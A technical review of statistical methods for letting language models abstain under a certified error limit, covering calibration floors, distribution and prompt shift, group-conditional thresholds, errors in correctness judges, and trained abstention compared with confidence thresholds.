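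*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) also measured how often abstaining withholds a right answer, for a method that makes a model question its own answer before committing to it. Averaged over eleven models, the method abstained on 12.3% of questions, and ordinary step-by-step answering got only 31.3% of those wrong. More than two thirds of the abstentions therefore withheld a right answer. The method still picked out mistakes better than chance, since ordinary answers were wrong about 13% of the time overall.

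### How few settings pass at strict limits

Kotte's comparison of 716 settings covered four sizes of Qwen2.5, plus Gemma-3-4B and Ministral-8B. The tasks were answering questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open (factual questions that people typed into Google) and two groups of MMLU subjects, finding names in text (three tests), and extracting data into JSON. The next table gives Kotte's error rates for Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, along with the floors they imply at a 10% limit.

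| Model size | TriviaQA: wrong | TriviaQA: least abstention | NQ-Open: wrong | NQ-Open: least abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 55% | 50.0% | 84% | 82.2% |
| 7B | 45% | 38.9% | 81% | 78.9% |
| 14B | 34% | 26.7% | 75% | 72.2% |
| 72B | 27% | 18.9% | 70% | 66.7% |

At limits between 5% and 20%, the most successful bound certified a threshold in 80 of 716 settings (11%). Of these 80, 72 were among the 88 settings in which the losses varied little. Those 88 were probably mostly JSON extraction, where the models made few mistakes. In the other 628 settings, the bound certified a threshold in eight. No threshold passed on NQ-Open, even at 20%. On question answering, 8% of the combinations of model and score passed at a 30% limit, and 13% passed at 40%.

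Kotte attributes these failures mainly to the floor, but the floor cannot explain all of them. With a floor of 18.9%, a model with a perfect confidence score could still answer four fifths of the TriviaQA questions. Kotte computed only two scores for the 72B model, both based on token probabilities, and across the models these had an AUROC of about 0.6 on TriviaQA. Agreement among ten samples reached an AUROC of 0.82, but Kotte did not compute it for the 72B model.

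Kotte's strict-to-lenient scan is probably also responsible. At a 10% limit, the betting bound cannot pass with fewer than 49 answers, so a scan that starts with only 20 answers stops immediately. Another procedure might certify more of these settings with the same scores.

### Which part of the ranking matters

AUROC measures how well a score ranks all answers, but the number that can be certified under a strict error limit depends on the few the model is surest about. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) tested nine scores on questions about medical images, using five open models that accept both images and text. On one benchmark, two scores had almost the same AUROC, 0.627 and 0.625, but at a 20% error limit, 2.1% of answers could be certified using the first and 7.1% using the second. Accurate probabilities didn't predict how many answers could be certified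 either. On SLAKE, a radiology-image benchmark, fewer answers could be certified using the score whose probabilities best matched the models' accuracy than using simple token statistics.

Those figures come from one threshold shared by all five models. On SLAKE, separate thresholds for the three most accurate models certified between 47.8% and 54.6% of their answers at the same limit. With the shared threshold, no score certified any answers at a 10% limit on any benchmark, and extra training on local questions did not change that.

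A hospital with a fixed number of labelled questions can use them all to set the threshold or use some to train a better score. With 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions and a shared threshold, Khanmohammadi and colleagues raised the certified share from 6.8% to 37.6% by using half the labels to retrain the score. For one model with a good score and only 500 labels, retraining cut the share from 48.7% to 5.1%, because it left too few questions to certify the threshold. Combining existing scores seems to help less. When Kotte combined them, AUROC rose by 0.004 on average and no additional setting passed.

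A score that measures only confidence in the answer cannot detect some mistakes. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) adds questions that have no answer, and models often respond to these as confidently as to ordinary ones. To keep such responses rare, a confidence threshold had to reject most of the questions that the model could answer correctly, and for a 14B model no threshold worked. A score for whether the question is answerable, in turn, could not separate right answers from wrong ones. The paper therefore has the model answer only when both scores pass their own thresholds.

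### When the questions or the prompt change

A certified threshold limits the error rate on questions like those in the calibration set. Kotte tested 16 combinations of model and dataset pair, calibrating a threshold for a 10% error limit on one dataset and applying it to the other. The models' overall error rates on the new datasets ranged from 40% to 84%. The error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of the 16 transfers, and stayed within it in the other two only because the system answered almost nothing. In all four transfers from TriviaQA to NQ-Open, between 39% and 56% of the accepted answers were wrong.

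Kotte then tried adaptive conformal inference, which updates the threshold after every question. Each update adds γ × (α − loss), where γ is a small step size and the loss is 1 for a wrong accepted answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. At each of the seven step sizes, 14 of 16 transfers again exceeded the limit.

These results are weak evidence against online updating, because the printed rule appears to have the wrong sign. The system answers when its reliability score is at or above the threshold, so a mistake should raise the threshold, but this rule lowers it. The rule also raises the threshold after an abstention, which makes further abstentions more likely. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5-14B abstained on only 8% of NQ-Open questions although 73% of its answers were wrong, while the 72B model abstained on every question in its two transfers.

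A correct update would still control only the accepted-and-wrong probability, not the error rate among accepted answers.

Kotte's second remedy is a monitor that keeps a running bet against each threshold, like the betting bound, and answers only while the evidence supports doing so. The monitor stayed within the limit on all 16 transfers, apparently because it could not certify any threshold. On easier streams it answered 65% to 97% of inputs. However, it needs the correct answer to every question afterward, including those on which it abstained. Kotte proves that no method that ever answers can guarantee the limit if feedback covers only the accepted answers and the questions can change arbitrarily.

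Changing the prompt can also invalidate a threshold, even if the questions stay the same. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, calibrated Qwen3-4B with a standard prompt on ARC-Challenge and then asked it to reason step by step. The error rate among accepted answers rose to 20.3%, against a 10% limit. Recalibrating with the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the acceptance rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Wording the prompt more formally made little difference.

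Distribution shift can also make a threshold too cautious. With a threshold calibrated on the harder MMLU-Pro benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B answered 28.8% of the ARC questions, compared with 69.5% after ordinary calibration on ARC. When the threshold was recalibrated on only 25 labelled ARC questions, the system answered none, because calibration requires at least 29 error-free answers. With 50 labelled questions it answered 27.7%, and with 100 it answered 55.9%.

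A less obvious change, from images in the calibration data to new ones, also matters. SLAKE has about 12 questions per image, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues put questions about the same images in both the calibration and the test data. When they required the guarantee to cover new images, which are mostly what a hospital will see, the certified share after retraining fell from 37.6% to 30.6%, and the threshold without retraining certified nothing.

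Prediction sets depend on the same assumption, and their coverage also falls when the subject changes. A set still shows the user some alternatives, but when a selective system is wrong, the user sees only one answer, which looks like any other accepted answer.

### Groups hidden in the average

A change in the proportions of different kinds of questions can raise the average error rate, even if each kind stays the same. Salem and colleagues calibrated a single threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ARC questions, then tested it on a mix in which half were hard. The next table shows how often the error rate exceeded 10% over 500 random trials. In the first two columns of results, difficulty is based on the model's own uncertainty about each question, which could exaggerate the problem. The last two use another model's uncertainty.

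| Model | One threshold | Separate thresholds | One threshold, other model's difficulty | Separate thresholds, other model's difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% | 39% | 7% |

Separate thresholds help because if each group's error rate stays below 10%, the overall rate does too, whatever the mix of groups. With a single threshold and no shift, between 9% and 11% of trials exceeded the limit, which is about what chance variation would produce in a test set of this size.

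To certify all groups at once, Salem and colleagues divide δ among the groups and the whole population. If δ = 5% is split equally across five tests, each test needs at least 44 error-free calibration answers at a 10% error limit, compared with 29 for a single test. Their method tries the threshold for the question's own group first. If the question doesn't meet that threshold, the method tries broader groups. It calibrates their thresholds on the questions that the narrower groups left unanswered.

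Without any shift, the method lowered the share of trials that exceeded the limit from 11% to zero for Qwen and from 9% to zero for Llama. It also lowered the acceptance rate from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama. On MMLU-Pro, where Qwen and Gemma were wrong on more than 56% of questions, neither model could answer any questions at a 10% limit.

Most of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. Salem and colleagues compared their method with a single threshold that accepted the same share of questions. For Qwen, the worst group then exceeded the limit in 1% of trials under either method, and the results for Llama were nearly as close. The usual single threshold, which accepted more questions, let some group exceed the limit in 70% to 96% of trials. A developer could therefore protect groups with one stricter threshold, but would need group labels to find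 out how strict to make it.

The proof also does not fully cover the experiments, which reused the same data to calibrate each level of the hierarchy so that they could accept more answers. It fully covers only a version that uses separate data for each level.

If every group has the same error limit, a group on which the model does badly will receive fewer answers. Similarly, equal coverage gave some groups larger and less helpful prediction sets.

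### When the correctness rule is wrong

Calibration counts an answer as wrong when it fails the correctness rule. Suppose the true error rate among accepted answers is e, the rule passes a share ℓ of the wrong ones, and it fails a share s of the right ones. The measured error rate is then

e(1 − ℓ) + (1 − e)s.

A lenient rule accepts some wrong answers, so a measured error rate of at most α guarantees only that the true error rate e is at most α/(1 − ℓ), because the second term cannot be negative. A strict rule rejects some correct answers, so even a system that is always right has a measured error rate of s. If s is above α at every threshold, the system has to abstain on every question.

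*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) measured both kinds of error against human fact-checking. The table gives some of the results for answers from five question-answering systems. The middle columns show average credit because some rules award partial credit. The last column applies the formula above with a 10% limit.

| Correctness rule | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from right answers | Highest true error rate at a measured 10% |
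|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% | 10.1% |
| Answer contains the reference | 5.8% | 28.4% | 10.6% |
| BEM | 39.5% | 15.3% | 16.5% |
| Model judge, right or wrong | 2.7% | 19.8% | 10.3% |
| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% | 10.8% |

The main risk, except with BEM, is unnecessary abstention. The model judge failed to credit a fifth of the correct answers, mostly because it relied on incomplete reference lists. FactForm, Feng and colleagues' own method, accepts any answer that matches a reference. It checks other answers against Wikipedia evidence that it retrieves using only the question.

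The last column assumes that the rule has the same error rates on accepted answers as on all answers. Wrong answers that the system accepts may be unusually plausible, so a judge could mark a larger share of them correct. A developer should check the judge on answers that the system would accept.

Strict marking also affects the choice of uncertainty score. In a pilot with 141 answers, exact match marked 42% of the right answers as wrong. Feng and colleagues used exact match to choose among ways of adjusting the models' stated confidence. At an acceptance threshold of 0.8, the chosen adjustments accepted 57 fewer right answers per 100 than the unadjusted confidence, and rejected only eight more wrong ones. In a repeat with new questions, the loss was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

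Random marking errors mostly make a system abstain more often. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels, Qwen's acceptance rate fell from 84.9% to 56.6%, and with 10% flipped it fell to 8.5%. The true error rate fell as well. Most accepted answers are right, so random flips make more right answers look wrong than the reverse. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) found similar robustness when it flipped up to 20% of the feedback to an online system. Neither test covers a judge that consistently accepts the same kind of false answer.

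The most direct remedy is to have people mark the calibration answers, which takes a few hundred judgements at moderate limits. If that costs too much, people can mark a sample and use it to correct a model judge:

- *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates from the sample how often the judge passes right and wrong answers, then allows for both rates, and for the uncertainty in them, when testing whether a model meets a standard.
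- *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) sends randomly selected cases to people throughout an evaluation. Its estimates stayed valid in simulations even when all the judges failed on the same 8% of cases, because validity depends on the random audits. Poor judges only increase the number of audits needed.
- *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) calibrates the judge itself on human labels and lets it abstain, so that the error rate of its verdicts has a limit.

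The limit on a judge's errors can be added to the limit on the answering system's errors only if both apply to the accepted answers. If the judge marks at most 10% of accepted answers as incorrect, and at most 5% of its verdicts on those answers are wrong, then at most 15% of them are actually incorrect. A 5% limit over all the judge's verdicts does not guarantee this, because its error rate may be higher on accepted answers.

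Human marks also contain mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for them if their frequency is known and if people's errors are independent of the judge's, both among correct answers and among incorrect ones. Independence may fail when a false answer is persuasive to both people and the judge.

Prediction sets depend on the rule too, but strict marking makes them larger, where it makes a selective system abstain.

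### Could a model learn to abstain instead?

Training can teach a model to say "I don't know" without a separate threshold. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compared three such training methods against thresholds, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three factual benchmarks. R-Tuning fine-tunes the model on examples that mark questions beyond its knowledge. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and, by default, 0 for abstaining. UCPO is similar, but its rewards change during training.

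Each trained model has one acceptance rate, so the researchers set the thresholds to accept the same share of questions. The table gives the percentage of accepted answers that were wrong, averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark. For the last column, the researchers first trained the model only to answer correctly, then used a small classifier to score its answers from the model's internal state.

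| Trained method | Trained to abstain | Original model, semantic entropy threshold | Trained for accuracy, classifier threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

TruthRL beat a threshold on the original model by answering more questions correctly, not by choosing better when to abstain. The original model would have been wrong on 84.3% of the questions TruthRL abstained on, and on 84.6% of those selected for abstention using semantic entropy. Training for accuracy alone gave a similar benefit and kept the threshold adjustable.

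Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5 moved its acceptance rate by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. A developer can still put a confidence bound on a trained model's error rate by testing it on new questions. But if the bound is too high, the model has no threshold to tighten, so the developer must retrain it or add one. The comparison did not certify any error rates, and its average error rates were all above 20%.

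*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* reached a compatible result using Qwen3-14B. It compared four versions of reinforcement learning against a separate selector trained on 8,000 marked answers to predict whether an answer is right. The baseline was the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer was true, adjusted using 500 calibration questions. The selector and the baseline each accepted an answer if its estimated probability of being right exceeded a threshold, which was 65% in one test and 85% in another.

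| Method | TriviaQA: accepted | TriviaQA: wrong | NQ-Open: accepted | NQ-Open: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own estimate | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Best reinforcement learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The selector accepted more TriviaQA answers with fewer mistakes. The differences between the reinforcement learning versions varied too much across three training runs to show that any change to the training helped. Training all three selectors took 1.9 hours, while the twelve reinforcement learning runs took 23.7 hours.

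The NQ-Open results show another failure under distribution shift, because the researchers fitted the probabilities on TriviaQA. At the 65% cut-off, 63% of the answers accepted on the model's own estimate were wrong. The selector did better, but under the study's scoring rule, which penalises mistakes more heavily at the higher cut-off, it would still have scored higher by never answering. Exact match overcounted errors on both benchmarks. In an audit of 150 responses, a reviewer accepted 40 that exact match had marked wrong, but correcting those marks did not change these conclusions.

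### Would stronger models remove the problem?

Most tests of single-answer guarantees use open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and benchmarks that are several years old, such as TriviaQA, NQ-Open and MMLU. Kotte lists larger and closed models as untested. Some earlier experiments used closed models, with GPT-4-turbo as a judge and Gemini Pro as an answering model, but both are several generations old. Feng and colleagues used a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for some of their answers, but they studied marking and confidence rather than a certified threshold.

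Stronger models have a lower minimum abstention rate. On TriviaQA, the minimum was 50% for the 3B version of Qwen2.5 and 19% for the 72B version. Once a model's error rate is below the limit, the minimum is zero and the system may be able to answer every question. Current leading models may already have error rates below 10% on the older benchmarks. If so, those benchmarks are of little use for measuring how well the models abstain at a 10% limit. The minimum rises above zero again when users ask harder questions or set a stricter limit.

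Training a model to answer more accurately can make its uncertainty scores worse. In the October study, training models for accuracy raised it by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every setting, but for Llama-3.1-8B the scores that needed no training often became much worse at ranking its answers. A classifier fitted to the newly trained model's internal state was less affected. Users of closed models usually cannot access that state, so they must rely on repeated sampling or the model's stated confidence.
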